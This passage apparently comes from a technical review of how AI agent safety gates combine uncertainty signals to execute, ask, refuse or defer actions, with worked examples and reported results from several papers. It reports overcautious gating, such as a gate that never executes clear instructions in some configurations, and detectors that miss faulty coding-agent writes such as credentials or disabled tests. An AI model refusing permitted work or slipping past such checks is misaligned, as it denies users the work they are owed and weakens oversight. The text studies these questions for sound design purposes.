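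If the disagreement exceeds one threshold, PROUR asks the user a question. Otherwise, if the remaining entropy exceeds another threshold, it looks for evidence with read-only tools. If neither is high, it acts. It asks first because the fact worth looking up may depend on what the user wants. Li and colleagues call the disagreement aleatoric and the remaining entropy epistemic. This reverses the labels used for an ensemble, because the disagreement in PROUR is between readings of a request, not between models.

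In 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, Lin and colleagues found that 89.1 percent of the missing information concerned the outside world and 10.9 percent concerned the user's wishes. An agent that asks the user whenever it is uncertain would therefore usually ask the wrong source. They also note that users may not know the facts and that each question uses up part of a limited interaction budget.

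PROUR completed 28.17 percent of the retail and airline tasks on average, 4.57 percentage points more than the best earlier method, and took 2.17 fewer steps. The agent was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Li and colleagues also trained a small model to write the questions, so the choice of source may not explain the whole gain.

PROUR's thresholds don't include the cost of a question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* applies a rule that does.

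In that 2026 paper, an agent facing an ambiguous question keeps a weighted set of possible meanings. It asks a clarifying question only if the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the burden of asking, and it can ask only a fixed number of them.

### Execute, ask or refuse

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, applies expected loss to a gate for robots that take instructions in plain language. The gate estimates the probabilities that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. It then executes the instruction, asks about it or refuses it, whichever has the lowest expected loss under this table:

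| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

These losses are preferences that an operator can change, not measurements. Asking about an unsafe instruction has a loss of 2 because the person may insist. The extra 1 is the expected loss from a one-in-twenty chance that the robot then executes the instruction, at a loss of 20.

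The best response depends on what might be wrong as well as on how likely the instruction is to be clear:

| Chance that it is clear | Otherwise it is | Execute | Ask | Refuse | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | ambiguous | 0.5 | 0.9 | 3.9 | execute |
| 90% | unsafe | 2.0 | 1.1 | 3.6 | ask |
| 30% | ambiguous | 3.5 | 0.3 | 3.3 | ask |
| 30% | unsafe | 14.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 | refuse |

CASEL, another gate that Derner discusses, chooses among six responses.

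CATWAY merges signals only to estimate these four probabilities, so the kinds of doubt stay separate. It has the language model classify each instruction ten times and rate its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk once. A logistic regression, fitted on 432 labeled household instructions, then combines the classifications and ratings.

The ratings matter because the ten votes were unanimous on 74 to 98 percent of the calibration instructions, depending on the model. A gate that uses only the votes has to decide how far to trust a unanimous one. Derner's version adds a fitted constant ν to the vote count of each condition. After ten votes for "clear", the estimated probability of "clear" is (10 + ν)/(10 + 4ν), and each other condition gets ν/(10 + 4ν). Under the loss table, executing beats asking when:

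P(clear) > 5 × P(ambiguous) + 2 × P(infeasible) + 18 × P(unsafe)

Substituting the estimates gives 10 + ν > 25ν, so the gate executes only if ν is below 5/12. The fitted ν was above that limit for two of the six model configurations, so the gate never executed a clear instruction with either of them. On TRUST-NAV, a set of smart-home instructions by other researchers, the gate's loss per instruction was 0.49 for both configurations, compared with 0.13 and 0.09 for CATWAY.

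Derner tested three small models, each with and without a reasoning step, on household instructions, two new robot settings and TRUST-NAV. The table gives the average loss per instruction.

| Gate | Household | New settings | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Threshold on the most probable condition | 0.367 | 0.077 | 0.117 |
| Fixed-weight sum of three risk scores | 0.601 | 0.171 | 0.193 |
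| Prompt that states the losses | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Prompt without the losses | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

The fixed-weight sum comes from the TRUST-NAV researchers and is the closest of these gates to a hand-weighted merged score. It did worse than CATWAY on average, but Derner fitted CATWAY to labeled data and left the sum's weights unchanged. On TRUST-NAV, the sum had a lower loss than CATWAY for both configurations of one model, Gemma 4. Outside the household data, CATWAY was not significantly better than the threshold on the most probable condition, which also keeps the four conditions separate. The results therefore support separating the conditions more strongly than the full loss calculation.

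Neither CATWAY nor the fixed-weight sum executed any of the 142 unsafe test instructions. But CATWAY executed only 72 percent of the clear household instructions, compared with 92 percent for the prompt without the losses, and it needed eleven model calls per decision, while the prompts needed one. Derner defined the candidate gates and the rule for choosing among them after seeing test results, which may make CATWAY look better than it is. The experiments used written instructions and scripted replies, and no robot carried out any of the plans.

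### When a good signal offsets a bad one

Separate thresholds can be useful even if every alarm leads to the same response. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) trained robots to imitate a human supervisor. A gate hands control to the supervisor if either of two signals, novelty or risk, exceeds its own threshold. Novelty is the variance among the movements proposed by an ensemble of control programs, so it reflects disagreement about what to do, not about the chance of failure. Risk is one minus a learned estimate of the chance that the robot will complete the task.

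Hoque and colleagues argue that the risk estimate is reliable only in situations similar to its training data. In an unfamiliar situation it may be low for no good reason, and in a sum it would offset the high novelty. Low novelty can likewise offset high risk in a familiar but delicate part of a task, where the programs agree on the movement but the robot often fails.

In simulation, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. After training with the full gate, it succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts. When Hoque and colleagues removed either novelty or risk from the gate during training, it succeeded in 49. With the supervisor available, the robot succeeded in all 20 attempts with the full gate, compared with 12 without novelty and 18 without risk.

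These experiments show that both signals are useful. They don't include a gate that adds the two, so they can't show that separate thresholds are better than a sum. The full gate also received more human help during training, about 44 supervisor actions per successful episode compared with 35 without novelty and 8 without risk, so some of its advantage may come from the extra demonstrations.

Lonkar (2026) proves in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* that any weighted average can hide a complete failure on one critical measure. Suppose the accuracy of payment amounts has a weight of 0.2. A system that gets every amount wrong and everything else right scores 0.8, which beats a system that scores 0.7 on every measure. The same is true for any weight w below 1, because the first system scores 1 − w and the second can have any uniform score below that.

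The SAFE-PRO gate had this problem when a dangerous step had almost no entropy. A conjunctive rule avoids it by allowing an action only if every signal is within its own limit, so no signal can make up for another that fails.

Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, compared a conjunctive rule with a weighted sum on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposes to write a file. Half the cases contained a fault and the rest were harmless. Three detectors looked for writes outside the permitted area, embedded secrets, and changes that weaken the tests. The sum used weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and refused a write at a total of 0.6 or more, settings taken from an example in a vendor's documentation.

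With these weights, no single detector could block a write. The sum admitted 56 of the 63 cases that the gate should have blocked, and it blocked the other seven only because they triggered two detectors with a combined weight of 0.70. The conjunction blocked all 63. But when Zabolotnii tuned the weights and threshold in hindsight, the sum matched the conjunction on every case, including two harmless writes that both methods blocked.

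A short proof shows when this happens. Let mᵢ be 1 if detector i finds a problem and 0 otherwise. The conjunction refuses a write if any mᵢ is 1. The sum refuses it if

Σ wᵢmᵢ ≥ t

where the weights wᵢ and the threshold t are positive. Suppose also that for each detector, the test set contains a case that triggers that detector alone. Then the two rules agree on every case if and only if t is no larger than the smallest weight.

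Both rules admit a case that triggers no detector, because its sum is 0. If t is no larger than the smallest weight, both rules refuse any case that triggers at least one detector, because its sum is at least t. Conversely, if t is larger than some weight wⱼ, a case that triggers only detector j has a sum of wⱼ, which is below t, so the sum rule admits it and the conjunction refuses it.

The sum therefore matches the conjunction only when any single alarm is enough to refuse the action, and then the relative sizes of the weights don't matter. Zabolotnii tried 114 combinations of weights and thresholds, and the 30 that matched the conjunction were those with a threshold of at most 0.25, the smallest weight.

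With graded signals, tuning an average can't make it exactly match a rule that requires every signal to be low. Suppose the rule requires each of two signals to be below 0.5. An equally weighted average needs a threshold above 0.49 to admit a case with 0.49 on both. It then also admits a case with 0.90 on one signal and 0.05 on the other, which averages 0.475 and which the rule rejects.

### The price of separate gates

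A conjunction can miss weak evidence that adds up. In the earlier example, two separate signals each indicated a 10 percent chance of failure, but the combined probability was 38 percent. A conjunction that limits each signal to 20 percent would allow the action at an expected loss of 3.8, although the loss from holding it would be only 2. Compensation can also be correct when two signals concern the same event, because a low risk estimate from an accurate signal should outweigh a high one from a poor signal.

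A designer can avoid both problems by combining the evidence about each event into one probability and then setting separate limits for different events. Derner tried this by adding a cap to CATWAY that forbids execution when the estimated chance of an unsafe instruction is too high. The cap added little to the average loss, at most 0.004 per instruction. The test doesn't show that the cap prevents harm, because CATWAY executed no unsafe instructions without it.

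False alarms also accumulate. If three gates each hold 5 percent of good actions and their mistakes are independent, the share of good actions that at least one gate holds is:

1 − 0.95³ = 0.143

If three gates each wrongly hold 5 percent of harmless actions and make their mistakes independently, together they hold 14.3 percent. Among 1,000 harmless booking changes, they would hold about 143 and lose about 285, whereas one such gate would hold 50 and lose 100. The combined rate would be 5 percent if the gates made their mistakes on exactly the same actions, and 15 percent if their mistakes never overlapped. To keep it at 5 percent with independent mistakes, the designer would have to lower each gate's rate to about 1.7 percent, which usually means letting more bad actions through.

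In ThriftyDAgger, the user specifies how often the robot may call for help, and the program sets separate thresholds for novelty and risk so that each is exceeded in that fraction of past situations. With a target of 1 percent, novelty triggered calls in 1.15 percent of time steps and risk in 0.79 percent, for a total of 1.94 percent, nearly twice the target.

Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, used a company's purchasing records to estimate the workload created by a gate with three limits. The gate escalates a step if the records contain too few examples of the situation, if the next step is too unpredictable (measured by entropy), or if too much money is at stake. With an entropy limit of 2 bits, 72.2 percent of steps passed, but 49.6 percent of purchases passed at every step. Tightening that one limit to 1.5 bits reduced these figures to 53.3 and 7.1 percent. In a simulated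 test on later purchases, the tighter limit raised the average number of human interventions per purchase from 2.26 to 3.02. The test counted any departure from what the company had done as an error. The share of purchases without an uncaught error rose only from 49.6 to 55.6 percent.

Using more thresholds also requires more data. A designer who tries ten values for one threshold compares ten gates, but trying ten values for each of three thresholds means comparing 1,000, and the best of them is more likely to have done well by luck. Testing the chosen gates also takes more cases. Lonkar calculates that showing with 95 percent confidence that an error rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 2,995 independent cases with no errors. If three separate error rates must all meet that limit with 95 percent confidence overall, the simplest correction divides the permitted 5 percent chance of a mistaken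 conclusion by three. Each rate then needs about 4,093 error-free cases, or roughly 12,300 in total if no case can count toward more than one rate.

Finally, a conjunction cannot block a bad action that all its detectors miss. Zabolotnii had a language model from another vendor write 124 further cases from a description of the policy and the three gates, without access to the gates themselves or the earlier cases. The conjunction admitted 35 of the 79 bad cases, and the tuned sum admitted the same 35. Some of these were outside the detectors' intended scope, such as placeholder passwords that the secret detector ignores on purpose. That left 16 misses among the 62 cases that the detectors should have caught, including real credentials inside connection addresses and settings that silently disable whole groups of tests. Every detector reported 0 on these cases, so neither rule could block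 them.

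## Whether variance adds anything to the failure probability

Combining signals cannot help if they all carry the same information. The total variance adds no information beyond the failure probability p, because it equals p(1 − p). Disagreement between ensemble members might add some, and the four views first differ on whether it does.

### What each view predicts

Suppose a gate faces 1,000 actions, each with a mean failure probability of 0.10, and has to let through 500 of them. The ensemble members disagree strongly about half of the 1,000. If the gate ignores this and picks at random, about 50 of the actions it lets through will fail. If the disputed actions fail 16 percent of the time and the others 4 percent, the gate can let through the others and have only 20 failures. If both groups fail 10 percent of the time, choosing by disagreement gains nothing. With s as the standard deviation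 of the members' estimates, disagreement adds nothing to the prediction of failures if

Pr(Y = 1 | p, s) = Pr(Y = 1 | p)

Someone who trusts a single probability expects actions with the same failure probability p to fail equally often, whatever their predictive spread s, once the failure predictor has used all the available information. If they don't, that person would refit p. Someone who fits a formula to both p and s lets the data decide, since any effect of s appears as a nonzero weight. The case for a variance penalty is stronger if actions with high s do fail more often than others with the same p.

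The arguments from regret and from checking would justify treating disputed actions differently even if disputed and undisputed actions failed equally often, because someone could still look up the answer. Comparing failures at equal coverage therefore tests only whether disagreement helps predict failure. Also, in the best-known experiments with two scores, the second score measures how unfamiliar an input is, not disagreement.

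### Adding familiarity to confidence

An early method of this kind is SIRC, which Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, designed for image classifiers that also receive pictures of things they were never trained to recognize. With the sign reversed so that a high score leads to rejection, the formula is:

doubt = (1 − c) × (1 + e^(−(f − a)/σ))

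Here c is the classifier's confidence, f measures how familiar the image is, σ is the standard deviation of f on the training images, and a is the value three standard deviations below f's mean on those images. For an image of average familiarity, the second factor is 1.05, so confidence alone determines the score. The factor rises to 2 when familiarity is three standard deviations below average and to 8.4 when it is five below.

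Xia and Bouganis chose this form because a plain sum gives up some ability to spot ordinary mistakes in order to spot unfamiliar images. But multiplying can still let through a very confident prediction on an unfamiliar image. An image five standard deviations below average familiarity, with a confidence of 0.999, has a doubt of 0.0084, which is lower than the 0.021 for an ordinary image with a confidence of 0.98.

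They trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, on 200 classes and tested it with nine collections of unfamiliar images. The version of SIRC that did best on these images replaces 1 − c with the entropy of the class probabilities. The table gives the percentage of unwanted cases that the classifier accepts when the threshold keeps 95 percent of its correct predictions.

| Unwanted cases | Entropy alone | Entropy and familiarity |
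|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 51.6 | 4.9 |
| Textures | 30.8 | 15.7 |
| Photographs of species | 28.0 | 28.5 |
| Classes similar to the known ones | 58.5 | 58.9 |
| Average of all nine collections | 38.2 | 30.1 |
| Wrong predictions on known classes | 54.1 | 54.0 |

Familiarity clearly adds information here, with almost no loss of performance on ordinary mistakes. But noise and textures account for more than four-fifths of the average improvement, and familiarity didn't help with classes that resemble the known ones. An agent's unfamiliar actions may be more like these classes, since an unusual database command looks much like a usual one. When mistakes on familiar images made up most of the loss, plain confidence did best.

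### Likelihood ratios

The theory behind combining scores turns out to favor a single probability. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about choosing between two hypotheses. Let p_c(x) be the density of input x among the inputs that a classifier gets right, and p_w(x) its density among those it gets wrong. For any given share of correct predictions rejected, a threshold on the ratio p_c(x)/p_w(x) lets through the fewest errors. By Bayes' theorem,

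odds that the prediction is right = (share right / share wrong) × p_c(x)/p_w(x)

The first factor is the same for every input, so the ratio ranks inputs in exactly the reverse order of the failure probability. Heng and Soh also prove that confidence is already optimal if it equals the true chance of being right for every input. Ordinary calibration is a much weaker condition, which a constant score can meet.

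Real classifiers don't meet the stronger condition, so Heng and Soh add two scores, s₁ + λs₂, where λ sets the weight of the second. If the scores are the logarithms of likelihood ratios r₁ and r₂, the sum is the logarithm of r₁ × r₂^λ. Their lemma makes this sum optimal if the true densities have the same product form. The density of correctly classified inputs must be proportional to the first score's density for those inputs times the second score's density raised to the power λ, and likewise for misclassified inputs. Two scores based on separate evidence meet this condition with λ = 1, and the rule is then the same as adding log-odds. Heng and Soh say they use such assumptions to clarify the structure of a good score and don't require them to hold in practice.

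The lemma is stated too broadly, because it allows each score to be any increasing function of its ratio. If the scores are the ratios themselves, the pairs (1, 4) and (2, 2) have the same product but different sums. The lemma is also limited in what it can show, because two scores that were both optimal for the true densities would rank every input identically, and adding them would not change the ranking. A combination can therefore help only if at least one of the scores is imperfect.

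In the experiments, the first score is usually the gap between the classifier's two highest raw outputs. The second is log(v/u), where u is the distance from the input to similar training examples that the classifier got right and v is the distance to similar ones that it got wrong. Heng and Soh tested two image classifiers, CLIP and EVA, on mixtures of ordinary and altered pictures, such as sketches, and a text classifier on product reviews. The table gives the error rate in percent, averaged over all levels of coverage.

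| Score | CLIP, seven image sets | EVA, four image sets | Reviews, with shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 8.43 | 5.43 | 13.9 |
| Gap between raw outputs | 5.67 | 4.11 | 14.1 |
| Neighbor distances | 5.89 | 4.31 | 14.2 |
| Gap plus neighbor distances | 5.01 | 4.00 | 13.8 |
| SIRC | 14.8 | 5.87 | 14.0 |

The combination lowered the average error, compared with the better of its two parts, by 12 percent for CLIP and about 3 percent for EVA. On the reviews, it was barely better than plain confidence. A second distance score, which fits bell curves to the right and wrong predictions, gave somewhat larger gains on EVA and the reviews. But for CLIP on one set of artistic renditions, adding this score to the gap raised the error from 0.81 to 1.09.

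Two further tests with CLIP indicate that combining scores helps when they draw on different information, as one would expect if both are rough estimates of the same failure probability. Confidence comes from the same outputs as the gap, and adding it to the gap lowered the error only from 5.67 to 5.61. Adding the two distance scores together gave 6.16, worse than neighbor distances alone.

The neighbor score also learns from labeled mistakes, so it is a small failure predictor. With only about one labeled image per class, or roughly 1,000 images, the combination matched the gap alone on ordinary pictures, and with ten times as many it did better.

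SIRC did worse than plain confidence in all three columns. One likely reason is that it treats unfamiliar inputs as probable errors. In Xia and Bouganis's tests, unfamiliar images belonged to none of the known classes, so every prediction on them was wrong. But a classifier can still be right about an unfamiliar image of a known class, such as a sketch of a cat. Whether unfamiliarity predicts failure depends on the kind of unfamiliarity, and a gate can learn that only from outcomes.

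### Mixing ranks on medical texts

Medical records provide a harder test, because many cases are ambiguous even to doctors. Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*, compared two formulas that use ranks instead of raw scores. The older one, HUQ, ranks each case by its doubt (one minus confidence) and by its unfamiliarity (how thinly the training data cover similar cases). For familiar cases it uses the doubt rank alone. For the others it uses a weighted average:

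score = (1 − α) × unfamiliarity rank + α × doubt rank

The developer chooses α, and the thresholds that separate familiar from unfamiliar cases, on a validation set. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that HUQ could rank an ambiguous familiar case above an unfamiliar one near the decision boundary, and they proposed HUQ-2 to correct this. With the unfamiliarity rank u and the doubt rank d both scaled to run from 0 to 1, it is:

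score = (1 − α) × u² × (1 − d/h) + α × d² × (1 − u/h)

The constant h is 1, 2 or 3, again chosen on validation data. This formula is risky as a gate. With h = 1, a case that ranks highest on both signals scores 0, the lowest possible value, so the gate would let it through. With h = 2 and α = 1/2, the same case scores 0.5, no more than a case that ranks highest on unfamiliarity and lowest on doubt.

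The three main tasks were predicting whether a patient dies in hospital, classifying diagnoses from outpatient visits, and assigning diagnosis codes to hospital records. The scores below are for rejecting up to half the cases, and range from 0 for random rejection to 1 for perfect rejection. Every combination in the table uses DDU to measure unfamiliarity.

| Task | Confidence alone | Unfamiliarity alone | HUQ | HUQ-2 |
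|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital deaths | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Outpatient diagnoses | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Diagnosis codes | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The combinations clearly beat their parts on two tasks. On the outpatient visits, DDU was useless and combining gained almost nothing, but a different measure of unfamiliarity, which scored 0.17 on its own, raised HUQ to 0.47. Results on five small datasets about depression and anxiety were too variable to show much. On two of them, every combination scored between −0.20 and 0.06, while one measure of unfamiliarity scored 0.11 on its own, and standard deviations were as high as 0.28. When Vazhentsev and colleagues let the system reject individual diagnosis codes instead of whole records, tuning made both formulas rank the codes in the same order as confidence did.

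The same paper compares a mean with a variance more directly. Dropout switches off random parts of a network on each run, so one trained network gives many slightly different predictions. Vazhentsev and colleagues scored cases either by the confidence of the averaged prediction or by the variance across runs. For hospital deaths the two scores did about equally well, at 0.48 and 0.49. For outpatient diagnoses the averaged prediction did much better, at 0.44 against 0.28, and for diagnosis codes both did worse than random. These tests used variance in place of the averaged prediction, so they don't show whether combining the two would help.

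Because the prediction of hospital deaths has only two outcomes, confidence and the difference between the two probabilities must rank patients identically. But the paper gives 0.38 for one and −0.27 for the other, so at least one of these figures is probably a mistake.

### How well methods separate the two parts

Disagreement can serve as a second signal only if a method can distinguish it from ordinary doubt. Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) compared nineteen methods and, as Paplhám and colleagues report, found a rank correlation of at least 0.78 between the estimated aleatoric and epistemic parts on standard benchmarks. They concluded that the two estimates capture the same notion of uncertainty. If two signals rank actions almost identically, combining them can do little to improve the choice of actions, whatever the weights.

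Paplhám and colleagues reply that the true parts may be correlated too. A blurred photograph can divide human judges and also mislead a classifier, so chance and ignorance are both high. They treated the spread of repeated human labels as the true odds and found a correlation of 0.87 between the true parts on CIFAR-10H, but at most 0.62 across the eight image datasets in DCIC. Whether a high correlation between estimates is a defect therefore depends on the dataset.

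Their own benchmark avoids this problem by comparing each estimate with the true regret. They ranked fourteen methods by how well each method's epistemic estimates identify regret, and again by how well the estimates help recognize unfamiliar inputs, choose which examples to label next, and decide which predictions to reject. The table gives the rank correlation between these rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. APPA-REAL consists of photographs of faces with several guesses of each person's age. Where there are two numbers, the first is for unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data and the second is for those that don't.

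| Ranking by regret compared with ranking by | CIFAR-10H | DCIC, median | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing unfamiliar inputs | 0.18 / 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.64 / 0.47 |
| Choosing examples to label | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Rejecting predictions | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Regret again, in a second training run | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

Some pairs of methods swapped places, with one ranking near the top for one purpose and near the bottom for another. The rankings by regret were mostly stable between training runs, so noise doesn't explain the reversals. A designer who picks an uncertainty method because it recognizes strange inputs well has little reason to expect it to find avoidable losses too.

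Agreement is high in the third row because true risk and true regret order the inputs in much the same way on most of these datasets. Their rank correlation on CIFAR-10H is 0.99, so a gate that rejects by failure probability there also rejects by regret.

Risk and regret, the avoidable part of risk, become less correlated as models improve, because more of the remaining error is due to chance. When Paplhám and colleagues trained networks on all the human labels for each DCIC image instead of one, the median share of regret in the true risk fell from 0.59 to 0.37, and the correlation between risk and regret fell from 0.95 to 0.76. On Treeversity#6, one of these datasets, the correlation between ranking methods by risk and ranking them by regret dropped to 0.25.

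Two estimates should help most on datasets like this, and Paplhám and colleagues measured how much they do. Their Pareto gap is the distance between the trade-offs of coverage, risk and regret that a method's own estimates can achieve and the best possible trade-offs, which the theorem on weighted sums describes. It is 0 for perfect estimates and 1 for a random ordering. Risk and regret clearly differ on two datasets, Pig and Treeversity#6. In the median over methods, the best weighted sum of a method's two estimates had a gap only 4 percent smaller than the best single estimate's on Pig and 9 percent smaller on Treeversity#6, leaving gaps of 0.40 and 0.28. These results overstate how much the sums help, because the weights were the best ones for the test data itself.

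Another 2026 experiment, by Jiménez and colleagues and described by Paplhám and colleagues, suggests a reason. The researchers retrained models on many datasets from a known artificial process so that they could compare estimated ignorance with actual error. The estimates captured only part of the variance between trained models and none of their bias, the error that remains after averaging across models retrained on new data.

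Paplhám and colleagues cite Wimmer and colleagues (2023) among the critics who dispute the measures themselves. To see why the measures are disputed, suppose the members of a large ensemble spread their estimates evenly between 0 and 1, as they might without any information about the odds. The total variance is 0.25, of which disagreement makes up only 1/12. The formula therefore attributes two-thirds of the uncertainty to chance, although the ensemble has no evidence about how much chance there is. If half the estimates are 0 and half are 1, the disagreement is 0.25 and the formula attributes none of the uncertainty to chance.

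It is unclear which of these ensembles represents more ignorance, but the gate's losses determine how much it would help to learn the true failure probability. Both ensembles have a mean of 0.5, so the gate holds the action at a loss of 2. Learning the true probability would reduce that loss by an average of 1.0 with the split ensemble but only 0.2 with the even one, because the probability is below the threshold of 0.2 half the time with the split ensemble and a fifth of the time with the even one. This agrees with Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), who, according to Paplhám and colleagues, argue that an uncertainty estimate should be defined by the decision it informs.

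### Repeated samples and ensembles of language models

Most language-model agents run on one set of weights, so a gate can't measure disagreement across an ensemble. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues observe that most research on uncertainty in language models estimates only total uncertainty. They suggest varying the model's parameters to probe gaps in its knowledge and varying clarifications of the request to probe its ambiguity. Sampling the same model repeatedly changes neither the parameters nor the clarifications.

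To see what the samples miss, write each ensemble member's estimate as

pₘ = θ + B + eₘ

where θ is the true failure probability, B is an error that all members share and eₘ is the member's own error. The spread of the pₘ depends only on the eₘ, because θ and B are the same for everyone. Suppose B is typically 0.10 and the eₘ are independent with a standard deviation of 0.05. With ten members, averaging reduces the individual errors to about 0.016, so the mean is typically off by about 0.101. The members' disagreement is 0.05, half the real error.

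For repeated samples from one model, everything the model learned wrongly belongs to B. If training taught it that the date field puts the month first, it may give the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, with no spread. More samples would only give a more precise estimate of that model's answer. A second model with different training data might have learned the right format, and the disagreement would be a warning. But separately trained models can also share B, so an ensemble doesn't guarantee a warning.

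Experiments with agents also give repeated sampling little support. Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, built an agent in which a small language model proposes each action and a larger one takes over the decision if the small one's uncertainty is too high. The agent first writes out its reasoning and then selects an action, so they could measure uncertainty at either stage. They concentrated on three measures that need no repeated sampling:

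- Sequence probability adds up −log of the probability of every token.
- Perplexity, in the form they use, averages these values instead of adding them.
- Mean token entropy averages how evenly the model spreads its probability at each token.

If every token has a probability of 0.9, the average negative log probability is 0.105 for a command of any length, but the sum is 0.42 for four tokens and 1.05 for ten. Using the sum therefore makes longer commands look riskier.

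Piatrashyn and colleagues recorded 2,411 steps of a Qwen3 model with 80 billion parameters in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and had GPT-5.2 label each step as correct or incorrect. The three measures' AUROCs for detecting incorrect steps were 0.704, 0.684 and 0.710 at the action stage, and 0.682, 0.616 and 0.596 at the reasoning stage. Sampling-based measures did worse even at the action stage. For example, counting the different meanings among the sampled answers gave an AUROC of 0.545. Because the labels came from another language model, some steps labeled incorrect may have been acceptable.

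The agent succeeded in 80.8 percent of 400 household episodes when it used GPT-5.2 as the larger model and perplexity as the signal for handing steps to it. The small model alone succeeded in 68.3 percent and GPT-5.2 alone in 78.3 percent. The larger model made about 15 percent of the decisions, and the total cost was $16.25, compared with $45.21 for GPT-5.2 alone. Handing over steps at random, at the same target rate, gave 77.0 percent, so about 70 percent of the improvement over the small model came from having the larger model take some of the steps, and the rest came from using perplexity to choose them.

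In MiniGrid, a simulated grid of rooms, deferring based on perplexity raised success from 85.5 to 95.0 percent, while deferring at random raised it to 93.0 percent. GPT-5.2 alone reached 99.0 percent. Piatrashyn and colleagues found that uncertainty-guided deferral did better than random deferral across their pairings of models, so the signal seems real, but it is modest.

In the household episodes, most handovers came late, because the small model became less certain as it went further down a failing path. A signal that rises after a mistake is useful for rescuing an episode, but less useful for a gate, which needs to stop the action that caused the trouble. All three measures also describe a single model's doubt about its own output, so the experiment compares versions of confidence and doesn't test whether disagreement adds to it.

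### A test of disagreement itself

The evidence supports adding a measure of familiarity to confidence when the deployment includes unfamiliar cases and logged outcomes show that those cases fail more often. It doesn't yet support adding disagreement to a failure predictor that already uses both.

A developer could test that claim by running every proposed action in a simulator, including those a gate would hold, so that every action has an outcome. The developer would then train two failure predictors on the same cases. Both would use confidence, familiarity and every other available feature, but only the second would use the disagreement among an ensemble of separately trained models. Each predictor would then choose the same number of actions to let through from a new set that deliberately includes unfamiliar ones.

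A gate that uses only failure probability and one that also uses variance would allow mostly the same actions, so the comparison depends on the few that differ. Suppose each gate allows 8,000 of 10,000 actions, including 400 that the other blocks. If 12 percent of the first gate's 400 fail and 8 percent of the second's, adding variance prevents 16 failures. The standard error of that difference is about 8.5, so chance could plausibly explain it. With 25,000 actions and the same proportions, the difference would be 40 failures with a standard error of about 13, which would be convincing.

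The simulator could also run each action twice, once directly and once after a check, and record how much the check reduces the loss. If checks reduce the loss more for disputed actions than for undisputed ones with the same failure probability, disagreement should be a factor in choosing which actions to check, even if it doesn't help predict failures.

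## Whether the merged score is still a probability

A gate can compare a merged score of 0.3 with a threshold whether or not 30 percent of the actions with that score fail. Some uses of a score need only a ranking of the actions, while others need a real probability.

### When the order is enough

Suppose the rental firm's staff can review 50 of the 1,000 changes proposed each day, and the gate sends them the 50 with the highest scores. The gate would send the same 50 if every score were squared or halved.

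Ranking changes by their squared failure probabilities works only if all failures are equally costly. Suppose one change has a failure probability of 0.02 and would lose 1,000, and another has a failure probability of 0.30 and would lose 10. Their expected losses are 20 and 3, so the first change should be reviewed first. If the firm has only the squared scores, 0.0004 and 0.09, multiplying them by the losses gives 0.4 and 0.9, and the second change is reviewed first instead.

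Chow's rule also needs a probability, because it compares the score with a ratio of losses. Any estimate of the risk over several actions needs one too. If 20 independent actions each have a failure probability of 0.01, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. If actions with a score of 0.01 actually fail 3 percent of the time, that chance is about 46 percent.

Some training methods improve how well a score ranks cases but make it less accurate as a probability. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) trains a logistic regression to predict language models' mistakes on multiple-choice questions. The regression combines a model's confidence with measures of how its internal state changes from layer to layer. In 41 of 45 model-task pairs, the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage was lower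 than with confidence alone. For Llama-3.2-3B on exam questions, the average fell from 50.5 to 28.7 percent.

However, the training gave mistakes and correct answers equal total weight. If a model gets 10 percent of questions wrong, this multiplies the odds of a mistake by nine, so a question with a true error probability of 10 percent gets a score of about 50 percent. Eusebi and colleagues mainly measured ranking, and they note that scores can rank nearly optimally and still be badly calibrated. A gate could use such a score unchanged if it has a fixed review budget, but not if its threshold is based on losses.

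### Why averaging calibrated signals fails

Suppose 1 percent of all actions fail, and two detectors each raise an alarm for 55 percent of the actions that will fail and 5 percent of those that will not. Among 100,000 actions, each detector raises an alarm for 550 failures and 4,950 successes. The failure probability is therefore 10 percent when a detector raises an alarm and about 0.48 percent when it does not, and both detectors are perfectly calibrated if they report these values.

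If the second detector is a copy of the first, two alarms still mean a failure probability of 10 percent. If the detectors are independent given the outcome, each alarm multiplies the odds of failure by 0.55/0.05, or 11:

1/99 × 11 × 11 = 1.22

Odds of 1.22 are a probability of 55 percent. The average of the two signals is 10 percent in both cases. With independent detectors, it compares with the true failure rates as follows:

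| Alarms | Number of actions | Average of the signals | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 550 | 10% | 55% |
| One | 9,900 | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| None | 89,550 | 0.48% | 0.23% |

The average puts the three groups in the right order, and its mean over all the actions is the correct 1 percent. But with the booking threshold of 20 percent, the gate would execute all 550 actions with two alarms, for an average loss of 5.5 per action, compared with 2 for holding them.

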